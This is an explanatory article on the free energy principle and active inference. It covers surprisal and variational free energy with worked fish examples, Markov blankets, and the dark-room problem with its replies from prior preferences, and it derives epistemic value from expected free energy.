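# Epistemic value in active inference and the claim that every self-organizing agent seeks information

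## Surprise, free energy and what the principle claims

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of what follows from something continuing to exist as a distinct thing. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In outline, the principle is that any such thing behaves as if it were keeping its own surprise low, where "surprise" measures how improbable its sensations are under a model of the world. Friston and collaborators built on the principle to develop active inference, a theory of perception and action in which agents choose what to do partly by how much they can expect to learn from it. Together, the principle and the theory suggest that all self-organizing systems are curious, not just clever animals.

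That suggestion rests on several steps of very different standing. To tell them apart one needs the quantities involved.

### Surprisal and its upper bound

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. It consists of a prior p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s before any observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), which gives the probability of observation o if the state is s. Their product is the joint probability p(o,s). Summing this product over all hidden states gives p(o), the probability of the observation under the model.

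The surprisal of an observation o is −ln p(o), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, one with probability 0.5 has 0.693 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6 nats. Surprisal is not a measure of felt astonishment, and it depends on the model as well as the observation. For example, dry air is very improbable for a fish but ordinary for a cat.

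Computing surprisal exactly means summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With two possible states that is easy. With all the arrangements of objects and lighting that could have produced one image on the retina, it is hopeless. Variational free energy gets round the sum by bringing in a belief q(s), any probability distribution over the hidden states, which need not be the right one:

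F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by the belief q. To see how F relates to surprisal takes one more tool, the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s)]. It is zero when the two are equal and never negative. (The reason is that ln x never exceeds x − 1, so the average of ln(p/q) under q cannot exceed the average of p/q − 1, which is at most zero.) Since p(o,s) = p(s|o) p(o), where p(s|o) is the correct belief after seeing o, the bound takes two lines:

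F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s|o)) + surprisal ≥ surprisal

Free energy therefore exceeds surprisal by the error in the belief. In machine learning, the negative of this quantity is called the "evidence lower bound". Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) point out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that this free energy is different from the free energy of thermodynamics.

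### Two ways to lower it

Take a fish whose model allows two states of the water, warm with probability 80% and cold with probability 20%, and whose temperature sense is right nine times in ten. A cold reading can arise because the water is warm and the sense errs (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) or because the water really is cold (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). Its total probability is 0.26, so its surprisal is 1.35 nats. If the reading arrives and the belief stays at 80% warm, then

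F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.18) = 1.86 nats

Bayes' rule lowers the belief in warm water to 0.08/0.26, or 31%, and F drops to 1.35. Changing the belief further can't reduce F, because the belief is now correct and the remaining 1.35 comes from the improbability of the reading itself. Swimming somewhere warmer can reduce F further by changing the reading.

| Reading | Belief that the water is warm | Free energy (nats) | Surprisal (nats) |
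|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80%, not updated | 1.86 | 1.35 |
| Cold | 31%, updated | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Warm | 80%, not updated | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Warm | 97%, updated | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Perception, on this account, is the move from the first row to the second, and action the move from the first to the third. A rearrangement of the formula makes the division of labour plainer:

F = KL(q(s)‖p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

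The KL term, usually called complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The average that follows it, E_q[ln p(o|s)], is called accuracy and measures how well the belief predicts the reading. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, shows that action can reduce free energy only by increasing accuracy, which it does by bringing the world into line with what the system already believes.

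The example also shows an awkward consequence of minimizing free energy. Suppose the fish has updated its belief, now gives warm water a probability of only 31%, and holds that belief fixed while it acts. A second cold reading would then have a free energy of 1.35 nats, and a warm one 2.19. If the fish acted only to minimize free energy, it would stay in the cold. To head for warm water, it has to keep expecting warmth despite the evidence of its senses, and that expectation then works as a goal.

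### Persistence and the Markov blanket

The argument for why living things should keep free energy low starts from the observation that they occupy a tiny part of the range of states open to them. A living fish is nearly always in water, within a narrow band of temperature and salt. The share of time it spends in each state, recorded for long enough, defines a probability distribution. Frequently visited states have low surprisal under that distribution, and the fish's surprisal averaged over time equals the distribution's entropy, which is low for a system that keeps to a few states. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low, which limits its tendency to drift into the many states it could not survive.

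The word "model" has changed its meaning since the worked example. It now refers to the statistics of the fish's own life, read as if they were a model, rather than to a set of expectations that the fish might carry in its nervous system. Persistence alone also doesn't guarantee low surprise. It implies only a steady state, meaning a distribution that stays the same over time, and Friston and colleagues remark that their formalism fits steady states of high entropy as well as low. Low surprise has to come from the further fact that organisms keep within narrow bounds.

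To speak of a system's beliefs about its surroundings, one also needs a line between the two. The principle draws it with a Markov blanket, a term from the theory of probabilistic networks. The blanket is a set of boundary states through which everything inside and everything outside affect each other. Once those boundary states are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside:

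p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) gives the surface of a cell as an example and says that a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions there almost at once. When a system has a blanket, its internal states vary with external states only through that boundary. Friston proposes reading the internal states as encoding a belief q about the external ones, and the motion of internal and active states as a descent on free energy. The mathematics is symmetric between the two sides, and Millidge notes that the environment can equally well be described as inferring the state of the organism.

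Friston argued that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever influences act only over short distances. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested this in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson took the net flow of the chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket. Conditioning on that flow should have reduced the statistical dependence between a spot's interior and its immediate surroundings from 0.075 nats to about zero, but it raised it to 0.130. This happened because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so holding it fixed makes them more dependent on each other. Conditioning on chemical concentration at the edge reduced the dependence only to 0.061. Only a band of surrounding fluid about as thick as the spot's own radius screened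 the interior from what lay beyond.

Similar bands also screened disks of the same size that contained no spot. The result covers one chemical system, summarised by a few averages at single instants, so it does not refute the general argument. It does suggest that a thin, membrane-like blanket cannot be taken for granted, and that a thick one is so easy to find that its presence is weak evidence that the thing inside is an organism.

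### From the brain to everything that persists

The free energy principle began in neuroscience. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference about the causes of sensation. *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston's precursor to the principle, restated this in statistical terms: recognising the cause of a sensation and learning how causes produce sensations both amount to minimising the brain's free energy. Friston and colleagues named the principle in 2006, and by 2010 Friston was proposing it as a unified theory of the brain that might explain perception, action and learning in terms of one quantity. The principle was already worded to cover any self-organizing system at equilibrium with its environment, but it was applied to brains and the argument for it was informal. The argument was that organisms must resist disorder but cannot compute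 their own surprisal, so they minimise a bound on it instead.

Millidge dates a second phase from 2013, when *Life as we know it* recast the principle as a formal statement about random dynamical systems with a Markov blanket. The older argument held that systems which fail to minimise free energy cannot exist, so those that exist must minimise it. Friston reversed the argument because he found it "somewhat tautological", and proposed instead that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". By 2022 Friston and colleagues were framing the programme as the question "if things exist, what must they do?" and calling the principle itself almost a tautology, a description of things defined in a particular way.

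The word "appear" in the 2013 sentence is an important qualification that later writers do not always keep. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* holds that anything that reaches a steady state away from equilibrium "can be construed" as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference, but *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) calls free energy minimisation "a physical necessity" for any system that persists as a distinguishable entity. The scope of the claim also depends on its assumptions. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering account, lists the steady state and the Markov blanket among its assumptions, so its conclusion applies only to systems that have both.

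### Description, mechanism and choice

Under the one name there are at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most general claim is that persisting systems can be described as minimising free energy. This claim is mathematical, and the open question is which real systems meet its conditions. It implies nothing about computation inside the system. Pearson, for example, constructed a variational free energy from the simulated chemistry of the spots, with a prior, a likelihood and a "belief" for each spot. It rose towards each division and fell afterwards, much as one might have hoped. But the equations of the simulation fully determine what the spots do, and they contain no beliefs, so an observer can draw a well-behaved free energy curve even for a system that infers nothing.

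A separate claim is that brains minimise free energy by an identifiable mechanism. The best-known candidate is predictive coding, in which higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones and the lower ones send back only the errors. Recordings from neurons can support or undermine this theory. Millidge stresses that whether theories of this kind are true does not depend on whether brains satisfy the mathematical conditions of the general principle.

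Another claim is that agents choose their actions by minimising expected free energy. Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. Choosing between courses of action requires comparing observations that have not arrived yet, so active inference adds another quantity, expected free energy, which includes a reward for expected information gain. This reward is the source of the claim that agents are curious, and it is not part of the description of persisting systems or of predictive coding.

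These claims are easy to conflate. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which introduces the principle to product designers, states two of them in one sentence: internal states minimise variational free energy, while active states minimise expected free energy, which governs "future-directed, goal-seeking behavior". In the 2013 derivation, internal and active states both minimise the same variational free energy, and there is no planning. The confusion is made easier by two uses of the term "active inference". When Friston concluded in 2013 that any system that exists will engage in active inference, he meant that it will act to lower its present free energy. Much of the later literature uses the term for planning by expected free energy. A reader who applies the 2013 conclusion to the later meaning will infer that everything that persists seeks information, without having seen an argument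 for it.

Once the fish is in warm water and its belief is up to date, its free energy is 0.30 nats, the lowest value in the table. Nothing in the calculation gives it a reason to explore the rest of the pond.

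## The dark-room problem and the reply from prior preferences

An old objection to the free energy principle is that if agents act only to keep their surprise low, they should look for the most predictable place they can reach and never leave it. A fish with no reason to leave a comfortable spot is a mild case of this problem. A dark, silent, empty room is about as predictable as a place can be, yet most animals don't spend their lives searching for one, and people would find days in one close to unbearable. So either agents do something besides minimising surprise, or dark rooms are more surprising to them than they seem.

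In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) traces the idea to a 1992 footnote where the mathematician David Mumford compared perfect prediction of the world to Nirvana. Mumford offered this as an observation about the cortex, and critics later turned it into an objection. Most of the argument since has been about predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's basic job is to minimise errors in its predictions of sensory input. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy reduces to a weighted sum of these errors, so the objection also applies to free-energy minimisation.

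### Surprise depends on the model

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) is a conversation between Thornton, Friston and Clark, who speak for information theory, physics and philosophy respectively. Thornton poses a dilemma about where the agent's probabilities come from. If they are the frequencies with which it receives different sensations, it can do no better than to shut out sensation altogether, so it should head for the nearest dark room. If it may instead interpret its sensations in any way, it no longer has to seek the dark room, but any behaviour will count as reducing surprise under some interpretation, and the hypothesis that agents minimise surprise becomes true by definition.

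Friston answered that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room minimises the entropy of the agent's observations, which depends only on how often each observation occurs. The free energy principle concerns a different quantity, the average surprisal of those observations under the agent's model. Two agents whose senses distinguish only light from dark illustrate the difference. One agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05, so each dark observation has a surprisal of −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats. The other agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.95, which makes the surprisal 0.05 nats. The table compares the two agents in a dark room, in a room where the lamp never goes off, and outdoors, where it is light 95% of the time.

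| Place | Entropy of observations (nats) | Average surprisal if the agent expects light | Average surprisal if the agent expects dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Lit room | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Outdoors | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.85 |

The dark room has zero entropy for both agents, but only the one that expects darkness finds it unsurprising. Friston pointed out that some animals do expect it, because they evolved to live in caves. Other agents would find a dark room surprising, much as a football supporter would be surprised to find the ground empty when a match was scheduled, even though an empty ground offers less to see.

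In the table, however, the agent that expects light has a lower average surprisal in the lit room (0.05) than outdoors (0.20), because average surprisal is lowest when the agent always receives the most probable observation. Defining surprise relative to a model has therefore only moved the agent from a dark room to a bright one. There are at least two ways to get it outdoors. One is to replace average surprisal with the KL divergence between the observations the agent brings about and those it expects, which is zero outdoors and 0.05 in the lit room. The other is to give the agent a model that expects change from moment to moment, so that constant light becomes surprising. Friston favoured this kind of model, arguing that a creature shaped by a changing world will expect to wander. It will still keep to what he called "well-trodden paths", so it has a reason to move about but not to go anywhere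 new.

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, distinguishes three versions of the dark-room problem. The negative problem is that minimising surprise seems to mean minimising stimulation, which the appeal to a model solves. The positive problem is whether an agent driven only by its expectations would ever play, explore or seize an unusual opportunity. The problem of triviality is whether the appeal to a model still makes any claim that evidence could contradict if "model" covers everything that evolution has built into an animal. Sims argues that the solution to the negative problem creates the other two.

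### Why the agent does not get used to the dark

Friston's answer works only if the agent that expects light keeps expecting it, but learning agents normally update their expectations. Suppose this agent got its probability of 0.05 for darkness from 20 past observations, one of them dark, and updates it by continuing to count. After 20 more observations in the dark room, it gives darkness a probability of 21/40, and a dark observation has a surprisal of 0.64 nats. After 360, the probability is 0.95 and the surprisal is 0.05 nats. The agent now has a cave animal's model, and the dark room suits it. A longer history of light would slow this change but not prevent it. The same problem arises for the fish in cold water.

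The occupant's hunger doesn't by itself solve the dark-room problem, because an agent that correctly predicts its own starvation makes no prediction error. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), quote Klein's answer that hunger in such a room is perfectly predictable: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

So the reply needs expectations that evidence cannot revise, and the usual candidates are expectations about the body. The brain receives signals about temperature, blood glucose and so on, and it expects the values that go with being alive. Staying in an empty room moves the signals away from those values, and eating brings them back. Sims asks why the brain doesn't respond to the resulting errors by revising its expectations. If the brain represents the body's needs as part of its model, those representations should update like the rest of it. If the needs are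 instead fixed features of the body, such as its metabolism, we still need an explanation of how they enter the brain's computation.

Sims finds an answer in the wider free energy principle, on which tissues and genes, as well as brains, can have expectations. Cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, because the two processes are chemically incompatible. Their daily rhythm continues without light cues. If a bacterium photosynthesises during its clock's night phase, the extra phosphate this produces resets the clock. One can describe the rhythm as a prior and the phosphate as a prediction error, although the bacterium has no brain. On this view, bodily expectations resist learning because natural selection revises them over generations.

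In the dialogue, Friston also said that evolution supplies the prior beliefs that define what will surprise an animal. Agents that seek dark rooms can exist only if they can survive there. He called this tautology deliberate and compared it to the one in natural selection, where fitness explains survival but is also inferred from it.

This is a reasonable account of why animals want food and warmth, but it relies mostly on natural selection, which doesn't favour persistence as such. Klein notes that a change in the environment can make an organism sterile, and so badly adapted, without affecting whether it continues to exist. Evolution depends on reproduction, which the free energy principle barely addresses. Selection may favour a male that risks its life to win a mate, even though it does badly at keeping itself in its usual states.

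Clark raised the related difficulty that average surprise can pick out a best model only once somebody has fixed a niche and a length of time to average over, and he saw nothing in the theory that fixed either. Friston replied that, under the principle, each environment has one optimal agent. Clark answered that a wood has many inhabitants, each adapted in its own way, and asked what "optimal" could mean there. Friston suggested ranking them by the entropy of their sensory states over time. But this ranking would favor animals with coarse senses. An animal that can register only two temperatures, for example, can never have a sensory entropy above 0.69 nats, however badly it fares.

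### Goals as a probability distribution

If an agent acts to fulfil an expectation that evidence can't change, that expectation functions as a goal. In active inference, the modeller writes the agent's goals as expectations of this kind, called prior preferences. They form a probability distribution p* over the observations or states that the agent "expects" to meet. In the 2015 paper that introduced expected free energy, Friston and colleagues described preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior".

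Body temperature is a convenient case. Let the preferences form a bell curve centred on 37 °C with a standard deviation of half a degree. The cost of a temperature T is then

−ln p*(T) = (T − 37)² / (2 × 0.5²) + constant

Surprisal is 2 nats higher at 38 °C than at 37 °C, and 8 nats higher at 39 °C than at 37 °C. A narrower curve would increase both differences. This narrowness is called precision, the inverse of the variance, and much of the later dispute depends on it.

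The same construction works for any goal that a utility function can express. If u(o) is the utility of outcome o, define

p*(o) = exp(u(o)) / Z, so that ln p*(o) = u(o) − ln Z

where Z is the sum of exp(u(o)) over all outcomes. Since Z is the same for every outcome, ranking actions by the expected log-probability of their outcomes gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Suppose starving has utility 0, being hungry 1 and being fed 2. The corresponding probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the surprisals are 2.41, 1.41 and 0.41 nats. Being hungry for certain costs 1.41 nats. So does a coin toss between starving and being fed, on average, and both options have an expected utility of 1. The translation also runs the other way, except that an outcome with zero probability becomes infinitely bad.

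Prior preferences are therefore just as flexible as utilities. The mathematics lets a modeller specify a preference for sitting in the dark as easily as one for food and company. Explaining that an agent leaves the room because its preferences give darkness a low probability amounts to saying that it prefers to be elsewhere.

One practical difference is that doubling every utility leaves all choices between gambles unchanged but raises the probability of being fed from 67% to 87%. This is harmless as long as only preferences count. Once the agent's score also includes information gain, which is measured in nats, the scale of the utilities determines how much the agent will give up to learn something.

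The word "expects" can mislead here, because preferences cannot be a record of what usually happens. Gershman and Daw, whom Sims quotes, asked whether someone who has been poor all her life should turn down a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be a rare state for her. They also asked whether a wolf that finds a glut of deer should eat only its usual amount. Sims answers that deeper expectations, such as having enough resources, can outweigh expectations drawn from experience, so the poor woman takes the ticket. This gives the right result, but her life has never matched the deeper expectation, and Sims grants that the deeper such priors lie, the more they seem to describe states of high utility rather than high probability.

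### Whether the reply explains anything

If p* can encode any goal, we must specify its contents before it can explain a particular action. Thornton illustrated this with four imaginary camera robots at a football ground. All four minimise surprise, and each has a pink blob in the corner of its image.

Thornton imagined robots in a stadium that behave differently because they assign different probabilities to what they see. The first bases its probabilities on how light falls on solid objects. It finds a blob mildly surprising, moves to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects fine texture and explores at random until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands the world much as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. The list could be extended indefinitely. Clark replied that selection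 would weed out most of these robots, so the choice of probabilities is less free than it looks, and Friston added that one model would have the lowest average free energy. That is a fair answer for populations with a history of selection, but it doesn't settle which probabilities to assign to a particular robot.

In 2020, the psychologists Sun and Firestone criticized Friston's remark that a dark room is surprising because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms. They argued that this is either false, since people may make no such predictions about themselves, or trivially true, since one can say the same of anything people do. For example, one could say that we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, or that we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds.

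Sun and Firestone compared this to a quarrel over behaviourism. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour. Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any evident reward, such as talking to themselves when alone. Skinner's explanation was that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that if people find whatever they do reinforcing, the word no longer explains anything.

Prior preferences can be chosen to fit any record of behaviour. If p* puts nearly all its probability on the outcomes that occurred, everything the agent did has a surprisal close to zero, and every alternative would have had a higher surprisal. Utility theory has the same problem, because a utility function can also be chosen to fit whatever the agent did. In both cases the remedy is to fix the preferences using one body of evidence and then use them to predict another.

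*Controlled Optimism* (2020), a reply by the psychologist Sander Van de Cruys with Friston and Clark, argues that a predictive agent has to be an optimist. The agent's model is biased towards favourable outcomes, such as adequate blood glucose in the middle of a famine, and the agent acts to bring them about. Some of these predictions are innate and very precise, while others come from habit or from parents and peers. As evidence that confident expectations reach deep into the body, the reply cites placebo treatments, whose effect on pain varies with the patient's confidence and extends down to the spinal cord. It answers the charge of circularity by arguing that explanations from desire can be circular too, since saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains little. It also makes a strong claim about testability, that once one has specified an organism, its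 niche and its initial expectations, "everything else must follow".

That claim is plausible for temperature or glucose, because physiologists don't need to watch an animal's choices to measure the range it can survive. They could then write down the preferences in advance and check the animal's behaviour against them. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the initial expectations that lead to giving or dancing. The placebo findings show that expectations can change what a body does, but they don't show that all motivation consists of expectations.

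In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone answer by adding to the dark room an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body requires. If an agent expects the states that maintain its body, this "Homeostatic Room" should be ideal, yet people would still want to leave. A defender can say that people also optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes, but then these predictions are the same as the desires that everyone already attributed to them. Whether a prediction is optimistic even depends on the person's desires, since a day of solitary meditation is a good day for an ascetic but not for everyone.

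An agent in the original dark room would get hungry as well as bored, so a preference for food was enough to make it leave. The Homeostatic Room meets all of the agent's bodily needs but still leaves it bored.

Friston claimed that the principle has content beyond the truism about surprise. In the 2012 dialogue he argued that agents can reduce surprise only by reducing a bound on it, so they must perform some kind of perceptual inference. He challenged the others to give an equally simple explanation of why animals perceive. Klein accepts that adaptive agents must perceive but thinks this rules out very little. He says Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher to deny that adaptive action requires causal contact with the world.

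### Beliefs or desires

The argument about explanation stems from a disagreement about what prior preferences are. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that action needs both beliefs, which should change when they fail to match the world, and desires, which call for changing the world instead. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, argues that desires are nothing more than webs of prior "beliefs". Van de Cruys and colleagues likewise see no essential difference between the two, and hold that precision determines whether an agent changes its mind or acts. For example, a child who expects to excel at mathematics but keeps failing will lower the expectation, and what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

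Klein argues against this, and *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out the argument in detail. Suppose that thirsty people drink because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to withstand contrary evidence, or a long spell without water would teach them that they don't drink when thirsty. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, the prediction must change immediately. So it must be both immune to revision and open to it. One could add exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts and hunger strikes, but the list is endless, and no animal is born with it. If desires are separate from beliefs, someone who learns that the water is contaminated stops wanting it and doesn't have to change any other beliefs.

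Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than the signals from the stomach. This redescribes the case, but to explain it, the theory would also have to predict which expectation gains precision and when. Junker and colleagues worry that in practice the answer will be that the agent adjusts the precision to suit its purposes, which would implicitly reintroduce desire.

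Sun and Firestone add the case of pessimistic predictions. Someone expects to drink too much on a night out, so they carry less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions make themselves come true, this expectation should make the person drink more. Similarly, people who foresee a stock market crash don't try to cause one. A theory with both beliefs and desires can explain the drinker's precautions, because the person believes they will overdrink and wants not to.

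Junker and colleagues think that two theories share a name. In the older one, which they call optimistic, a single set of predictions both describes the world and drives action, and Klein's argument applies to it in full. The newer one, which dates from the 2015 work on expected free energy, separates these two roles. Its standard computer models use one matrix (A) for how hidden states produce observations and another (B) for how actions change those states, both updated by experience, and a third (C) for preferred outcomes.

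Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. The cautious drinker can be modeled the same way, with the forecast of a drunken evening in A and B and the preference for a sober one in C. The leading textbook of active inference still describes the contents of C as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter, but "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. Junker and colleagues conclude that the contents of C act as desires.

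Storing preferences in a separate matrix helps only if they also change differently from beliefs. In 2021, Sajid and colleagues built an agent that learns its preferences by Bayesian updating, so it comes to prefer whatever it has observed most often. In a simulated environment where it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a diner who orders at random, notices having eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and happily eats spaghetti for life. An agent that formed its preferences this way in a dark room would come to prefer the dark. Separate preferences therefore explain why agents don't get used to the room only if those preferences come from something other than the frequency of outcomes.

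This settles much of the dispute, but the newer theory loses the original attraction of explaining everything by prediction alone. It explains why an agent leaves the dark room by appealing to desire-like states, as reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory do. *Predictive Processing* (Klein, 2020), a letter responding to Sun and Firestone, describes the original toolkit as having "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" and adds that capturing a behaviour mathematically doesn't show how it is produced. Brains have to work fast and within tight limits on energy and space. When a lion is approaching, a system that passes on only its errors may need more rounds of guessing and checking than it has time for.

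Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and offer a different diagnosis. They trace the paradox to the traditional belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. If a model exists to control behaviour, it may be inaccurate in useful ways, as when a fish in a cold pond keeps "expecting" warm water.

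This removes the puzzle of why certain expectations don't change with the evidence. Such fixed expectations suit simple regulation, where the agent only needs to counteract disturbances. They suit planning less well, since an animal that has to find food needs to know where the food is. They also leave little room for curiosity, because information is useful only to an agent whose beliefs can change in response to it. An agent that seeks information needs accurate beliefs as well as preferences, and the separate matrices provide for both.

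### Leaving the room and exploring

Preferences explain why an agent leaves a room it doesn't like, but not why it would explore a place it has no particular reason to like. Sims calls this the positive problem, and the other published reply to Sun and Firestone addresses it. In that reply, *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent that must keep prediction error low in the long run has to reduce its uncertainty about the world now, even if its errors rise for a while. In their formal version, expected free energy includes a reward for information, and an agent that already knows its dark room can't earn that reward by staying. They add that this reward arises "naturally out of the mathematical formalism". Much of their argument depends on that claim, which the letter asserts without a derivation.

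Sun and Firestone object that "the long run" is too vague. It could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and a flexible horizon can accommodate almost any behaviour. They also give examples of activities that seem to serve no later prediction, such as rereading a favourite poem or finally deciding to take a trip when terminally ill.

The patient's trip counts against the idea that people learn now in order to predict better later, because the patient has little time left in which to predict. It doesn't count against a direct reward for information, which would apply even on the last day of life. The familiar poem offers almost no new information, so it counts against both ideas, and a simple preference for the poem explains the example better. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not account for rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but they don't consider this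 a failure because they regard the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses.

Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer had already proposed a more direct solution in 2013. Dissatisfied with the appeal to evolved priors, they suggested that agents maximise mutual information instead of minimising entropy. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. An agent whose observations never vary has no uncertainty about them to reduce, so the dark room scores zero, the lowest possible value. Pure static also scores zero, because it varies constantly but has no connection with anything else. The highest-scoring places are varied but still intelligible. This gets the agent out of both the dark room and the Homeostatic Room, but it replaces the goal of low surprise, so it doesn't show that an agent seeking low surprise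 would be curious.

Some proposals try to derive exploration from preferences. Sims reports the suggestion that when several outcomes are about equally attractive, an agent will visit them all instead of settling on one. If a fish prefers two ponds equally and tries to match its preferences, it will divide its time evenly between them, even long after it has learned everything about both. Learning plays no part in this behavior, though it may look like exploration from outside. Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that agents come to expect their errors to keep shrinking, and so prefer places where there is still something to learn. That would produce real curiosity, but only because the agents' preference is for learning itself.

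Preferences can also make information useful as a means to an end. A hungry agent that doesn't know which of two doors leads to food may do well to listen at both before choosing. The occupant of the Homeostatic Room has no such need. Suppose the room has a closed door, and the occupant thinks a garden and a corridor are equally likely to be behind it and doesn't prefer either. If the occupant's preferences are fully satisfied and will remain so, opening the door has no value under those preferences, but it has a value of 0.693 nats under a reward for information.

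## How expected free energy rewards gathering information

In active inference, an agent compares plans, which are fixed sequences of actions, by a score called expected free energy. This score includes rewards like the 0.693 nats for opening the door.

The definition that Friston and colleagues gave in 2015 keeps the form of variational free energy but averages over future observations as well as hidden states. It also replaces the ordinary generative model with one that has the agent's preferences built in:

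G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Here π is a plan, and q(s|π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state if it follows that plan. E_q averages over the agent's joint forecast of states and observations, q(o,s|π) = p(o|s) q(s|π). The biased model p̃(o,s) gives high probability to whatever the agent prefers. The best plan has the lowest G.

The formula for expected free energy shows a reward for gathering information only when its terms are rearranged. Researchers do this in two ways.

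### Pragmatic value and epistemic value

Suppose the agent's preferences concern observations, like the preference for a body temperature near 37 °C. The biased model then factors into p̃(s|o) p*(o), and

G = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(s|o)] − E_q[ln p*(o)]

The average E_q[ln p*(o)] is the plan's pragmatic value, the expected log-probability of its outcomes under the prior preferences. To find the information, add and subtract ln q(s|o,π), the belief the agent would hold after following the plan and observing o:

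G = −E_q[ln p*(o)] − E_q[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)] + E_q[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p̃(s|o)]

The middle average is epistemic value. It is the KL divergence between the belief the agent would hold after an observation and its earlier forecast, averaged over all possible observations and weighted by their probability. An observation that would leave the belief unchanged adds nothing to the average.

The last average is a leftover. It measures how far the agent's belief after an observation would differ from the belief that the biased model supports, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) names it the expected evidence bound. If it is close to zero, one can drop it:

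G ≈ −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Since the leftover can't be negative, the short form never exceeds the original. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* marks the step with an approximate equality sign. In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) avoid the approximation by taking the short form as the definition and keeping the preferences separate from the generative model.

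An agent that can't compute its future beliefs exactly also has to approximate them. With exact Bayesian beliefs, epistemic value is never negative. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) shows that when the approximation is poor, the computed value can be strongly negative, and that maximising it then no longer promotes exploration.

### Risk and ambiguity

The other split begins with preferences over hidden states. The biased model factors into p(o|s) p*(s), where p(o|s) is the ordinary likelihood, and

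G = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p*(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

G = KL(q(s|π)‖p*(s)) + E_q[H[p(o|s)]]

The KL divergence is risk, the distance between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. The other term, where H stands for entropy, is ambiguity. It measures how noisy the agent expects its observations to be, given the states it will visit. In dim light, the same object can look different from one glance to the next, so turning up the light lowers ambiguity. Minimising risk alone is KL control, an older method from engineering, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) describes this version of G as KL control with ambiguity added.

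This split is exact as long as the biased model uses the ordinary likelihood. But modellers often want to state preferences over observations, since an agent can check what it observes. If they replace the risk over states with a risk over observations, KL(q(o|π)‖p*(o)), they drop the expected evidence bound again.

Once risk concerns observations, the two splits agree exactly. Epistemic value is the mutual information between hidden states and observations, which is a difference between two entropies:

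epistemic value = H[q(o|π)] − E_q[H[p(o|s)]]

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the observation is overall, and the second how unpredictable it would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Substituting this into the short form gives

G = −E_q[ln p*(o)] − H[q(o|π)] + E_q[H[p(o|s)]]

The first two terms add up to the risk, and the third is the ambiguity. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that risk and ambiguity each contain one of the two parts of the epistemic value.

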